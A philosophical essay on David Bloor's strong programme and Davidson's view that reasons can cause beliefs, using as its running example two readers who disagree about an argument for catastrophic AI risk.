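# Whether reasons can be causes of belief, and what this means for explaining true and false beliefs alike

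## The symmetry principle and the question about reasons

The strong programme is an approach to the sociology of science that David Bloor, Barry Barnes and their colleagues at the University of Edinburgh developed in the 1970s. Its adherents look for the causes of scientific beliefs, both those scientists still hold and those they have abandoned. Its best-known tenet is the symmetry principle, which says that the same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs. One of several objections philosophers have raised to the principle concerns reasons. People sometimes believe something because they met good evidence for it or followed a good argument, and it is not obvious that this is the same type of cause as a prejudice or a wish.

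An example about AI illustrates the difficulty. Ruth and Martin read the same argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Roughly, the argument is that companies will build systems more capable than people, nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and people may therefore permanently lose control of them. Ruth comes to believe the conclusion, but Martin does not.

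Someone who accepts the argument will probably say that Ruth believes it because the argument is good. But Martin read the same pages and was not persuaded, so the argument's quality cannot by itself explain the difference between them. The explanation must also include something about Ruth, perhaps what she already believed about computers or how closely she followed the steps. Someone who rejects the argument will say that Martin saw through it and that Ruth has a weakness for science fiction. Both explain agreement with their own view by the merits of the case and disagreement by psychology. Bloor aimed his principle at this habit among historians and philosophers of science.

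### The four tenets

Bloor set out the programme in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976, second edition 1991). He used "knowledge" as a sociologist would, to mean whatever a group collectively accepts as knowledge, true or not, and gave four tenets for studying it.

The tenet of causality is that the sociologist should look for the conditions that bring a belief about. A causal account of a chemist's belief that a certain catalyst works might mention the yields she measured, the textbook she learned from and the supervisor who taught her which readings to distrust. Only some of these causes are social. Bloor never confined the causes to social ones, and he wrote in the tenet itself, "Naturally there will be other types of causes apart from social ones". He repeated the point decades later. Shahryari (2021), in *A Tension in the Strong Program*, quotes him denying in 2014 that the word "strong"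 meant that "nothing but society acts as a significant cause of belief". In Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), Bloor called it "completely indefensible" to read the programme as the view that neither the world nor the evidence influences scientists.

The tenet of impartiality holds that true and false beliefs both need explaining, as do rational and irrational ones, and successes and failures. In 1400 nearly everyone believed that the sun went round the Earth, and nearly everyone now believes that the Earth goes round the sun. A historian who explains only what misled the people of 1400 still has to explain today's belief, since very few people today have checked the matter for themselves either.

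Symmetry also requires that true and false beliefs be given the same kind of explanation. In Bloor's words, "The same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs." Suppose that two savers each take a neighbour's word that their bank is safe, and that one neighbour is right and the other wrong. A trusted neighbour's word explains both the true belief and the false one. The savers have different neighbours, but the causes need only be of the same type. Bloor (2016), in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*, used banks to make a related point against the American sociologist Robert Merton. Merton had described how a rumour that a bank is unsound can come true because it frightens depositors into withdrawing their money. He applied this idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy only to things that go wrong. Bloor replied that it also helps to explain why a sound bank is sound, since depositors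 who trust a bank leave their money in it. The example is about the effects of a belief rather than its causes, but Bloor's objection was that Merton used a general mechanism to explain only failures, which is the kind of fault the symmetry principle is meant to correct.

The last tenet, reflexivity, is that the sociologist's methods must apply to sociology too. Otherwise, Bloor thought, sociology would be a counterexample to its own theories. He applied the tenet to his own work. When Briatte asked him where the strong programme came from, he explained it by the training of the people involved rather than by its being correct. He said that he, Barnes and the historian Steven Shapin all had scientific training and the habits of mind that go with it, and that David Edge, the former radio astronomer who hired them, had probably picked them for that reason. He thought a more humanistic trio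 would have produced something very different.

This does not make all beliefs equally good. Bloor complained in the same interview that critics had turned a call for equal curiosity about true and false beliefs into a claim that the two are equally valid. Anyone who says that the same types of cause explain true and false beliefs already distinguishes between the two.

### Explaining only the errors

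Bloor thought that most writers on the history of science routinely broke the symmetry principle. They sorted beliefs into right and wrong, then looked for what had caused the wrong ones, such as economic pressure or religious and national prejudice. They didn't look for causes of the right ones because in their accounts, as Bloor put it in a passage that Shahryari quotes, "logic, rationality and truth appear to be their own explanation".

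The philosopher Imre Lakatos turned this into a method. He called the part of the history of science that a theory of good method can reconstruct "internal history", and used psychological and social causes to explain only the rest. Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, made it a rule that sociologists may explain a belief only where its rational merits cannot. Freedman (2005) quotes this rule in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*.

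Newton-Smith (1981), a critic of both camps, gives the clearest picture of what these writers had in mind. In *The Rationality of Science*, he compares their practice with Newtonian mechanics, in which a body at rest or moving at a steady speed in a straight line stays that way unless a force acts on it. Physicists therefore look for a force only when a body departs from this natural state. Lakatos and Laudan, whose view Newton-Smith summed up as "Sociology is only for deviants", likewise treat rational belief as the natural state and use social causes only to explain departures from it.

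The comparison with uniform motion is fairer to the rationalists than it may look. Every theory leaves something unexplained, and physicists do not fault Newton for not explaining uniform motion. Rationalists can also appeal to ordinary practice. If a woman takes an umbrella because rain was forecast, people do not look for a further psychological explanation. But Newton-Smith pointed out that a natural state in one theory may be something to explain in another, and he doubted whether the comparison fits belief at all.

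His historical examples give some grounds for doubt. In the early 1800s Thomas Young proposed a wave theory of light, but most of his contemporaries kept Newton's view that light consists of particles. Historians who think Young plainly had the better theory have tried to explain why others didn't accept it, citing hero-worship of Newton, Young's awkward way of presenting his ideas and an anonymous attack on him in the *Edinburgh Review*. Historians who think the wave theory was still the weaker one on the evidence of the day don't need these factors, and only have to show that Young's contemporaries saw its weakness. The explanation a historian gives therefore depends on the historian's own judgment of the two theories.

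Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed space that exists independently of the bodies in it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach counted only observation and experiment as evidence, so he had to explain Newton's belief by something other than evidence. But if making his physics fit his metaphysics also counts in Newton's favor, the belief may have been the most reasonable one available. It would then no longer be put down to a social or psychological cause, because a philosopher had changed his mind about what counts as rational, even though nobody had learned anything new about Newton.

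Bloor's central complaint is a strong one. If historians let their evaluations of beliefs decide which causes to look for, they will find causes that match those evaluations, whatever actually happened. Reasons may still explain some beliefs, but "it was the rational thing to believe" explains a belief only once somebody has shown how its being rational made a difference to the person who believed it.

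### Good reasons and operative reasons

Much of the quarrel comes from failing to distinguish whether a belief is true, whether it is well supported, and why a person holds it. Almost any combination of answers is possible. A gambler's hunch about the next race may be true with nothing to support it. For two centuries physicists had excellent support for Newton's mechanics, which is not strictly true. A juror may correctly believe that the defendant is guilty, and have the fingerprint evidence in front of her, but believe it because of his accent.

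The juror's case requires a further distinction, between good reasons and operative reasons. The fingerprints are a good reason for her belief because they support it, whether or not anyone holds the belief because of them. The accent is her operative reason because it is why she in fact holds the belief. She knows about the fingerprints and could cite them if the judge asked, but they are not why she believes it.

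Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, call the link between a belief and its operative reasons the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, distinguishes having reasons for believing from believing for reasons. Epistemologists also use the word "operative", for instance in Sylvan's *Epistemic Reasons II*.

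One consideration can be both a good reason and an operative one, as the fingerprints are for a second juror, whom they did convince. An operative reason can also be a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Justification vs. Explanation* describes Galahad, who is doing something pointless because he mistakenly thinks it will serve an indefensible end. His reasons explain what he is doing but do not justify it.

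Whether a good reason actually caused a belief is a question about what happened, and in the history of science it can be hard to answer. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves, the faint ripples predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. Other physicists tried to repeat the result and failed, and by 1975 they agreed that something had been wrong with his experiment. Iseda's *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* follows the later dispute over why they rejected his claim. Harry Collins, a sociologist outside the Edinburgh group, interviewed the physicists and found that they weighed factors such as an experimenter's honesty, nationality and personality, and the laboratory's reputation. Allan Franklin responded by listing scientific grounds for rejecting the claim. Weber had blamed the failures on his rivals' method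 of processing the signal, but a few of them tried his method and still found nothing. Weber also admitted that he had made an error in his data analysis.

Franklin's list makes a good case that it was reasonable to reject the result. For the list to explain the rejection, the physicists must also have known these facts and turned against Weber because of them. Collins's interviews at least address why the physicists rejected the result, though what people tell an interviewer about their motives is weak evidence too. The two men disagreed less than they seemed to. Collins replied that he had never called the physicists unreasonable. He accepted that the scientific grounds mattered and held only that they were not enough to settle the dispute.

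Newton-Smith made the same demand of rational explanations. To explain rationally why a scientific community gave up one theory for another, a historian must show that the community had a particular aim, say finding true theories, and that the new theory was better by that standard on the evidence then available. This establishes that the scientists had a good reason to change. The historian must also show that they saw the new theory was better, and that seeing this led them to change. Newton-Smith accused Lakatos of leaving out this second requirement. Lakatos was content if the episode fitted his own model of good method, even if the scientists had never held that model. In Newton-Smith's view, this makes rationality a kind of invisible hand that guides scientists without their knowledge.

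Explaining Ruth's belief by saying "because the argument is good" has the same fault. It identifies a good reason for the belief but leaves open whether she believes for that reason. She may have followed every step and been convinced. Or she may have picked up the belief from close friends who had worried about AI for years, and used the argument as a respectable way to defend it.

### Where reasons fit in a causal account

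Suppose Ruth did believe because of the argument. What should a follower of Bloor do with that fact?

One possibility is that reasons are not causes. On this view, giving a person's reasons shows that the belief made sense but not what caused it, just as checking a sum shows that the total is right but not why the clerk wrote it down. A sociologist who looked only for causes could then mention Ruth's friends, her schooling and the week she happened to read the piece, but would have to leave out the argument. That seems a serious omission, because if Ruth would drop the belief on finding a flaw in the third step, then that step has something to do with why she holds it.

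The other possibility is that reasons are causes. Donald Davidson made this the more familiar view by arguing in 1963 that a person's reasons for acting can cause the action. The view is also popular for belief. In the publisher's description of the essay collection *Well-Founded Belief*, causal accounts of what it is to base a belief on a reason are called the most natural kind, though hardly any version is said to have won wide acceptance. Bloor's tenet of causality can include reasons as causes, since he always allowed for causes that are not social.

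Bloor's tenet of symmetry raises a separate problem. Suppose that Martin's disbelief, unlike Ruth's belief, has little to do with the argument. His savings are in AI companies, and he would rather not think about it. A sociologist who explains both accurately will cite an argument for Ruth and a financial interest for Martin. If those are two types of cause, the explanation breaks the symmetry principle. If they are one type, we need to know what makes them so, and a type broad enough to include both may also be broad enough to accommodate Lakatos, who cited reasons for some beliefs and interests for others. Shahryari raises a version of this worry against Bloor.

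The symmetry principle is in trouble only if reasons explain one person's belief and something else explains the other's, which may not be the case here. Martin may have read as carefully as Ruth did and not accepted a premise he found doubtful. Then each of them has an operative reason, the sociologist cites reasoning in both cases, and the symmetry principle is satisfied even though one of the two must be wrong about AI.

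## How a reason can cause a belief

A follower of Bloor who wants to know what caused Ruth's and Martin's views must know whether their operative reasons are among the causes. In the 1950s many philosophers would have denied that they are. As Glock (2014) recounts in *Reasons for Action*, most philosophers from Descartes onwards had treated actions as bodily movements caused by inner acts of will. Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein discredited these acts of will, and philosophers who followed them denied that reasons cause actions at all. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Donald Davidson most of the credit for overturning this consensus, beginning with his 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". The article is about actions, but its main argument also applies to beliefs.

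### The reason a person acted on

The article, now the first essay in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), is about explanation by a person's own reasons. Davidson called this "rationalization", but "reason-explanation" is less misleading because he did not mean an excuse made up afterwards.

Davidson argued that anyone who acts for a reason has a favorable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that what he is doing is an action of that kind. He called the attitude a "pro attitude", a term he meant to cover desires, moral principles, tastes, a sense of duty and passing whims. A man can have a pro attitude towards drinking a can of paint, and one day give in to a lifelong desire to do it, without ever thinking it worthwhile. The pro attitude and the belief together make up the person's primary reason. People seldom state both. A gardener who says she is pulling up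 weeds because she wants a beautiful lawn can leave her listener to infer that she thinks weeding will help.

Davidson's best-known example is a man who comes home and flips a switch. He turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson holds that the man did only one thing, which can be described in these four ways. The man's wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but he had no reason for alerting the prowler, even though the two were the same event. A reason therefore explains an action only under a description that connects with what the person wanted and believed.

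Davidson's opponents could have accepted most of this, but they denied his next claim, that the primary reason causes the action. He argued that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. In one of his examples, which he used to make a different point, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either desire, together with the belief that poison will achieve it, makes sense of the poisoning. Perhaps only one desire moved the poisoner, and he may himself be wrong about which. Since both make sense of what he did, something else must distinguish the one that moved him. Davidson's answer is that only that desire caused the poisoning.

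Davidson did not present this as a proof, and it is not one. In his lecture notes on the article, Speaks (2004) describes the main argument as the claim that there is no real alternative. The alternatives in 1963 were mostly about context. A. I. Melden had discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. The driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and in this setting raising his arm is signalling. Davidson replied that all of this could be true without explaining why the driver raised his arm, because he could have had a reason to signal but been waving to a friend. Anyone who denies that "because" is causal in "he raised his arm because he wanted to signal" has to explain what it does mean.

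### Objections from logic and from laws

Many philosophers thought that reasons were too closely tied to actions to cause them. On a view that comes from David Hume, a cause and its effect are distinct things that people learn by experience go together. But wanting to turn on the light seems to be connected to turning it on by meaning, not just by experience.

Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, yet something did cause the fire. Similarly, calling an injury a burn mentions its cause, but the injury and the flame are still two separate things.

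The reply matters even more for beliefs, because the premises of a valid argument logically imply its conclusion whether or not anyone has ever thought about them. But Ruth's accepting the premises and her accepting the conclusion are separate events. The first may happen on Tuesday evening and the second on Wednesday morning, and nothing in the logic of the argument prevents the first from causing the second.

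Another objection was that causation requires laws, and no laws link reasons with actions. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré accepted that ordinary causal statements imply generalizations, but pointed out that someone who acts because of a threat might not do so again in the same circumstances. Davidson agreed that no precise laws link reasons with actions and thought there never would be any, but he denied that a causal explanation has to include one. Someone who sees a rock hit a window knows why the window broke, even though nobody has a law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Or suppose one newspaper reports a hurricane on page 5 on Tuesday, and another reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13 on Wednesday. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but it would be foolish to look for a law relating events reported on those pages. Davidson concluded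 that a causal statement implies only that some law covers the two events under some description, possibly one that nobody has thought of yet.

If this is right, Martin is not a counterexample to the claim that the argument caused Ruth's belief. The argument can cause her belief without persuading everyone who reads it, just as a rock can break one window and bounce off the next. Someone should be able to find out what was different about the second window, and anyone who explains Ruth's belief by the argument still has to explain what was different about Martin. But they can know what persuaded Ruth before they know why Martin was different.

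The philosopher Carl Hempel tried to supply the missing laws. He proposed explaining an action by adding to the person's beliefs and desires the premises that rational people in such circumstances act in a certain way and that this person was rational. In a later essay, *Problems in the Explanation of Action*, Davidson objected that such "laws" only define rationality. We can find out whether a person is rational in this sense only by seeing whether her conduct fits them, so her rationality adds nothing to the explanation. The same objection applies to explaining a scientist's belief by her rationality.

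### What changes when the topic is belief

A reason can cause a belief without including a pro attitude. Ruth does not have to want AI to be dangerous to believe that it is, and if she believed it because she wanted it to be true, that would count against her. In place of a primary reason, she usually has another belief, or something she has seen or heard, whose content supports the conclusion. Davidson treated beliefs this way, writing that people believe rain will help the crops because of induction, hearsay or reading.

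Desires can still produce beliefs, but explanations that cite them are of a different kind. *Explaining Our Own Beliefs* gives examples of both (Jones 2002). Mrs. Red sees her husband's car parked outside and concludes that he is home. Mr. Crimson expects sunshine tomorrow because he badly wants to have a picnic. Jones calls the first explanation epistemic because it presents the belief as the outcome of a process that aims at truth, and the second pragmatic because it presents the belief as serving some other goal. Jones also describes explanations that mention no goal, such as that Mr. Rose thinks his boss is scornful because he resents her. On this account, a belief can serve a goal without the person having that goal in mind or deciding what to believe, much as a body keeps its temperature steady.

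Davidson's argument applies to Mrs. Red with little change. Suppose she sees the car and hears a floorboard creak upstairs, and either would support her belief. If she believes it because of the car, something besides the car being good evidence must make this true, since the creak is good evidence too. The natural answer is again that seeing the car caused her belief.

This is the causal account of the basing relation. McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, finds it plausible that reasons must contribute causally to any belief that someone bases on them. On the interventionist account, a cause is something that would make a difference to the effect if one could change it and leave everything else alone. In Ruth's case, someone could show her a mistake in the argument's third step while her friends, job and reading habits stayed the same. If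 her belief would then disappear or weaken, the third step was helping to sustain it.

### Lehrer's lawyer

Keith Lehrer published the most famous counterexample to the causal account in 1971. A lawyer is defending a man who everyone thinks committed a series of gruesome murders. The lawyer has complete faith in tarot cards, and he takes them to show that his client did not commit the last murder. Convinced by this, he goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated but sound proof that his client is innocent of that murder. He understands the proof and sees that it is conclusive. But the crimes are so horrible that nobody can accept the conclusion on the basis of the proof, and the lawyer could not accept it either if he did not trust the cards.

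Lehrer thought that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, although the proof did not cause his belief. If knowing something on good evidence requires that the evidence cause the belief, the lawyer would not know this. According to *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference* (2019), epistemologists have disagreed about the case ever since. Some hold that a theory must accommodate the lawyer's knowledge, while others deny that he knows or that he bases his belief on the evidence.

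The juror who had the fingerprints in front of her but believed the defendant was guilty because of his accent was an easier case, since she merely knew about good evidence. The lawyer has worked through his evidence and appreciates exactly how strong it is, which is why people feel that it ought to count as his reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two main ways that evidence could be the basis of a belief without having caused it. The counterfactual account requires only that the evidence would have caused the belief in the right circumstances. The idea is that a good reason might have produced the belief if the actual cause had been absent. Lehrer raised a difficulty for this account by adding that the horror of the crimes would have stopped the lawyer from believing the proof. A defender could reply that the proof would have convinced him if both the cards and the horror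 had been absent. But if the account allows two obstacles to be removed, it is hard to see why it shouldn't allow more, and then almost any evidence a person has come across would count as the basis of his belief.

Doxastic (belief-related) accounts require only that the person believe the evidence to be a good reason. The lawyer believes this about his proof, so the proof is his basis. But the juror may also sincerely tell the judge that the fingerprints are excellent evidence, even though only the accent moved her. The doxastic account therefore fails to distinguish a person's reason from a rationalization that she happens to find convincing. Nor is it clearly necessary that the person approve of the reason. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes customers who come to believe that a bar sells hot pretzels because of subliminal messages they do not know they are receiving. It treats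 as plausible the claim that a customer who responds reliably to such messages knows about the pretzels, though he could have no opinion on whether the messages are a good reason. I expect many people would hesitate over that, because it is not obvious that the message is the customer's reason for anything, but the example still gives some reason to doubt that approval is necessary.

Lehrer's example is about knowledge, and even if he is right about knowledge, the causal account can still hold as an account of explanation. He concluded that the lawyer's justification has to rest on the evidence, but that the belief itself need not. A historian explaining why the lawyer believed in his client's innocence must still cite the cards, because if they had come out differently, the lawyer would have gone on believing in his client's guilt.

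Lehrer's description may also be incoherent. People who see that a proof is conclusive usually accept what it proves. If the lawyer does see this, the proof is probably helping to keep him convinced now, whatever first convinced him, and readers who say that he knows may have this in mind. If the proof does nothing to sustain his belief, he may not have understood it.

A belief can be started by one thing and sustained by another. Jones imagines a parent who once believed in a son's innocence out of love and now believes in it because the evidence is conclusive. Ruth may have picked up her view of AI from her friends and worked through the argument a year later. If she would now keep the view even if her friends dropped it, but would give it up if the argument were refuted, the argument has become her operative reason. A sociologist who asks only where she got the view, or a philosopher who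 asks only whether she can defend it, will miss this change.

### Causal chains that go wrong

The lawyer example shows at most that a good reason can support a belief without causing it. Other examples show that a good reason can cause a belief and still not be the reason someone holds it.

Davidson himself found the problem in the case of action. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the action, and they would make sense of it as reasons, but he did not let go on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson said that reasons must cause actions in the right way, but he despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

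Brewer (1995), in *Mental Causation*, applies the problem to belief. In his example, a woman knows there are five boys in a room. A hypnotist has arranged that her next belief, whatever it is, will make her believe there are twelve children there. She sees that there are seven girls, and so comes to believe there are twelve children. Her belief is true, and it depends causally on beliefs that prove it, but she did not add five and seven.

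The same thing could happen with the argument about AI. Suppose Ruth reads it and is so frightened that she hardly sleeps for a month, after which every disaster seems likely to her, including this one. The argument both supports her belief and caused it, but she does not believe it because of the reasoning, and a horror film might have had the same effect.

One can often detect a deviant chain by asking what would have happened if the reasons had been different. If the woman had seen eight girls, the hypnotist would still have made her believe there were twelve children, whereas someone who was adding would have believed there were thirteen. If the sleepless Ruth discovered a mistake in the third step, she would probably remain just as frightened. But the test misses some cases. Brewer also considers a benevolent hypnotist who always implants the correct answer. The woman would then believe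 there were thirteen children whenever there were thirteen, but she would still have no idea why she was right. Brewer thinks that a person who reasons must have some grasp of why her conclusion is correct, and that this grasp must help produce the conclusion.

Moya (1998), in *Reason and Causation in Davidson's Theory of Action Explanation*, traces the trouble to Davidson's separate demands that the reason make sense of the action and that it cause the action. A deviant chain meets both demands, but separately. Moya uses inference as a model for joining them. When someone properly draws a conclusion from premises, she draws it because she sees that it follows. This seems to me to describe correctly what the sleepless Ruth lacks. It is not a definition, however, since it contains another "because", and one can imagine a hypnotist interfering there too. It would not help to add that the person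 consults a rule of logic and applies it since, as Brewer argues, she would then need a further rule for applying that one, and so on without end.

Even when a causal chain is normal, a belief or desire can help cause something without being a reason for it. Asarnow (2021), in *Action and Rationalization*, describes someone who walks to the library to get a book and keeps to the sunny side of the street to avoid the ice. Both desires help cause the same walk, but the desire to avoid ice is not her reason for going to the library. Beliefs can also have causes that are not reasons for them. Ruth read the argument because she believed that a friend had recommended it. Without that belief she would never have come to worry about AI, but the recommendation may not be one of her reasons for worrying. To identify her reasons, we have to look at both what caused her conclusion and how the contents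 of her beliefs bear on it.

This problem defeats any attempt to define believing for a reason in purely causal terms, and Davidson gave up on such a definition for action. But most useful causal notions are just as hard to define. A person remembers an event only if the event caused her present impression in the right way, and nobody concludes from the difficulty of defining "the right way" that memory is not causal. Historians and sociologists only need to tell the cases apart more often than not, and asking what would have changed Ruth's mind is usually enough for that.

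### Do reasons have effects as reasons?

A more radical worry comes from Davidson's own theory of the mind. In "Mental Events" (1970) he held that mental and physical events cause each other, that whenever one event causes another a strict law covers them both, and that there are no strict laws about mental events as such. To make these claims consistent, he identified each mental event with a physical event. On this view, Ruth's coming to accept the third step is also an event in her brain, and the law that covers it is a law of physics, which contains no terms for arguments or AI.

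Ted Honderich objected that only some of an event's properties are responsible for its effects. If a heavy book falls on someone's foot and breaks a toe, it does so because of its weight, not its subject. If the laws that connect Ruth's thoughts involve only physical properties, then what her thoughts are about may be as irrelevant to her conclusion as the book's subject is to the broken toe. In that case her reasons would cause her belief, but the fact that they are reasons would make no difference.

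Davidson answered in *Problems in the Explanation of Action* that which properties people treat as causally effective depends on the kind of explanation they want. Geology, biology and economics all rely on rough generalizations that hold when other things are more or less equal, and so do explanations by reasons. He added that, apart from such interests, every property of every event is causally effective. That goes too far, because it implies that the treatise's subject helped to break the toe after all. The comparison with other sciences is much better. Prices do not appear in the laws of physics either, but nobody infers from this that a rise in the price of bread has never caused a riot.

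Another idea from "Mental Events" gives a more direct answer. Davidson thought that two events could not differ mentally without also differing physically. If so, Ruth could not have accepted a different premise without her brain being in a different state, and that state might have had different effects. If the treatise on negligence were replaced with an equally heavy one on tax, the toe would still break. But if Ruth's premise that nobody knows how to make advanced AI pursue the intended goals were replaced with the premise that engineers have solved this problem, she would no longer reach her conclusion. What her premise is about therefore makes a difference in the sense that McCain's kind of account requires of a cause.

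This shows that the content of a reason can have effects, but not that it makes a difference whether the reason is a good one. A bad argument that Ruth mistook for a good one might have convinced her just as much.

### Explaining by reasons without causes

Some philosophers have never accepted Davidson's argument. The anti-causalist in D'Oro's paper *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist* holds that explaining an action means showing that it was the thing to do, given the person's goals and beliefs, and that this does not involve causes. D'Oro's example is her own trip to a conference in Dublin. She cared about the conference's theme, but she had also always wanted to see the city, and her partner Mark suspected that this was her real reason for going. Davidson would take Mark to be asking which desire caused her to go, whereas on D'Oro's view he is asking which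 reason makes the most sense of her going, given everything he knows about her.

When two reasons make equally good sense of an action, D'Oro's anti-causalist asks, for example, whether a woman who went to a conference would have gone if it had been in Reading. If such questions give no answer, the anti-causalist accepts that the matter is undecided and denies that causes could settle it, since that would be like settling a tennis match with a game of football. Alfred Mele, who defends the causal view, replies that there is a fact about why a real person acted, even if nobody ever discovers it, and that an account without real psychological processes treats people like characters in a novel.

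I think Mele is right, and his point is especially important for the history of science. Historians are good at finding reasons that would make sense of what scientists believed. Lakatos arrived in this way at explanations that, according to Newton-Smith, did not require the scientists to have held the standards he credited them with. A definition that makes the most sensible reason the real one has a serious defect, because it rules out the possibility of this mistake. The question about Reading also looks very much like a test for a cause, since it is about what would have happened to her trip if one thing had been different.

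Glock points out that when people give their reasons, they usually mention facts about the world, not facts about their own minds. Ruth says, "Nobody knows how to control these systems," rather than, "I believe that nobody knows how to control these systems." Glock therefore places the real dispute between Davidson, who officially identified reasons with states of believing and desiring, and those who identify them with what a person believes or desires. Causal explanation can accommodate the second view. Glock himself notes that one may deny that reasons are causes and still hold that explanations by reasons refer to causes associated with them. Ruth's reason is that nobody knows how to control the systems. Her believing this causes her to accept the conclusion, and she can believe it even if it is false.

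### Mental causes that are not reasons

Even if reasons are causes, believing something for a reason differs from merely being caused to believe it. Davidson's *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) illustrates the difference with a young man who badly wants to have a shapely calf and comes to believe that he has one. His wish causes the belief. It also gives him a reason to want the belief, because holding it is pleasant, but no reason to think that his calf is shapely.

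Davidson says that in such cases "there is a mental cause that is not a reason." The question of rationality arises only if the cause is mental. If a passing bird causes someone to believe that an airplane is flying by, he is mistaken, but this does not make his belief irrational, since a bird cannot support or fail to support anything. A wish has content, as a premise does, but the young man's wish does not support what he believes.

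He did not claim that every mental cause of this kind produces irrationality. Humming a tune, for example, may bring a forgotten name to mind without any irrationality. He was interested in people who fail by their own standards, such as someone who believes something despite thinking the evidence is against it. A false or foolish belief need not be irrational in this sense. Belief in flying saucers or astrology, he wrote, may have an ordinary explanation by reasons if it rests on what the believer takes to be evidence.

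Davidson noticed that there is no puzzle about a mental cause that isn't a reason for its effect when the two are in different minds. If I grow a beautiful flower so that you will come into my garden, my wish causes your desire to see the flower but is not a reason for it. To explain how a wish can get around a person's own standards, he proposed that a single mind may contain partly independent groups of beliefs and desires that affect one another in the same way. Not everyone thinks this proposal is necessary. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* quotes John Heil's suggestion that when people act against their better judgment, a desire may simply have more force than the importance they assign to it. Davidson's distinction between causes that are reasons and causes that are not doesn't depend on dividing the mind, so that dispute can be left open.

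The distinction applies to the version of Martin whose savings are in AI companies. If he follows the argument, can't find anything wrong with it and still thinks the danger is negligible because the alternative is too unpleasant, he is in the young man's position. Ruth is not, if the argument convinced her. Both beliefs have causes, but the cause of hers is also a consideration that supports what she believes. This is why the philosopher Robert Nola later used the idea that reasons are causes against Bloor.

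Real cases are often more mixed. Martin's savings might not have influenced his reasoning directly, but only led him to read many articles by people who think the danger is exaggerated. If those articles convinced him, he has operative reasons for his disbelief, and his financial interest explains why he encountered those reasons and not others. Ruth's friends may have influenced her belief in the same way. Finding a social cause for a belief therefore doesn't show that the person holds it without reasons.

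Davidson's distinction does not separate true beliefs from false ones, but he thought no observer could draw it from a neutral position. To see a premise as someone's reason for a conclusion, an observer has to see that the premise bears on the conclusion, and can judge this only by their own standards of reasoning. Someone can therefore use reasons to explain a belief about whether AI is dangerous without taking a position on the question, but the explanation still depends on the explainer's view of what counts in favor of what.

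The believer, too, treats the two kinds of cause differently. Jones argues that the more firmly a person accepts a non-epistemic explanation of one of her present beliefs, the weaker that belief becomes. If Martin accepted that only his savings kept him from worrying, he would find it hard not to worry. But Ruth could learn that the argument caused her belief and keep believing as before. Jones also observes that people who readily explain other people's beliefs by causes such as wishes tend to explain their own by the evidence. So Martin might well think that he had been weighing the argument all along, and that Ruth's belief was the one that needed a psychological explanation.

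## Bloor's view that reasons are themselves natural and social causes

If Davidson was right, Ruth's reasons can be among the causes of her belief. Bloor never disputed this. Freedman points out that Bloor and Barnes accepted that every culture has good reasons for beliefs, and that such reasons can cause people to hold them. But they thought a historian should not stop after finding that an argument convinced someone. Bloor also wants to know why that person counted the argument as a reason.

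### Finding something a reason is a natural event

Bloor is a naturalist who holds that human thinking is part of the natural world and that scientists can study it as they study everything else. In his view, forming a belief is an event with causes, like catching a cold or learning to ride a bicycle, and so is coming to see something as evidence. He learned to think this way partly from experimental psychology at Cambridge, which he described in his interview with Briatte as hard-nosed work on motor skills, perception and learning.

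In the same interview, Bloor compared two versions of the view that knowledge comes from experience. Early European positivists, he said, treated experience as a physiological and psychological process that people could study in a laboratory. Later writers treated it more like a revelation, which gives certain knowledge to anyone who looks carefully in a good light. Bloor objected that the later view takes experience out of nature. He made a similar complaint about historians who treat rationality as its own explanation.

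Suppose Ruth studied philosophy, and her teachers praised her for following arguments to conclusions she didn't like. Martin is a structural engineer who learned to distrust predictions about structures nobody has built or tested. Both understand the argument about AI. Ruth thinks that plausible premises are a reason to accept what follows from them, even if nothing like it has ever happened. Martin thinks they are a reason to run some tests. A follower of Bloor would explain both views by citing the argument and the training that led Ruth to give it much more weight than Martin does. This explanation doesn't imply that either is irrational.

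Barnes and Bloor went further and saw no sense in calling a standard "really rational as distinct from merely locally accepted as such". According to Freedman, they were contrasting standards that arise from social interaction with standards that have a transcendent or supernatural source. A naturalist with only these options would have to choose the first.

Kusch, in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*, discusses philosophers who take another option, however. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows this. Suppose sailors in one port predict storms from the evening sky, and sailors in another from the entrails of a fish. Both methods are locally accepted, but only one reliably predicts storms, and that is a natural fact that doesn't depend on what anyone accepts.

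Tim Lewens used this idea against Bloor's statement that there are "only locally credible reasons" for preferring one scientific theory to another. Lewens granted that we can't prove to everyone that our standards are reliable, but said they may be reliable anyway. Kusch doubts that Lewens's reply defeats the sociologists' relativism, but the reply does show that a naturalist can reject supernatural standards without concluding that all standards are social.

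A method's reliability can explain sailors' trust in it only if its successes affected them or their teachers, so Bloor's question about causes remains. But naturalism implies only that their trust has natural causes. Bloor needed further arguments to show that some of these causes are social.

### Evidence needs background assumptions

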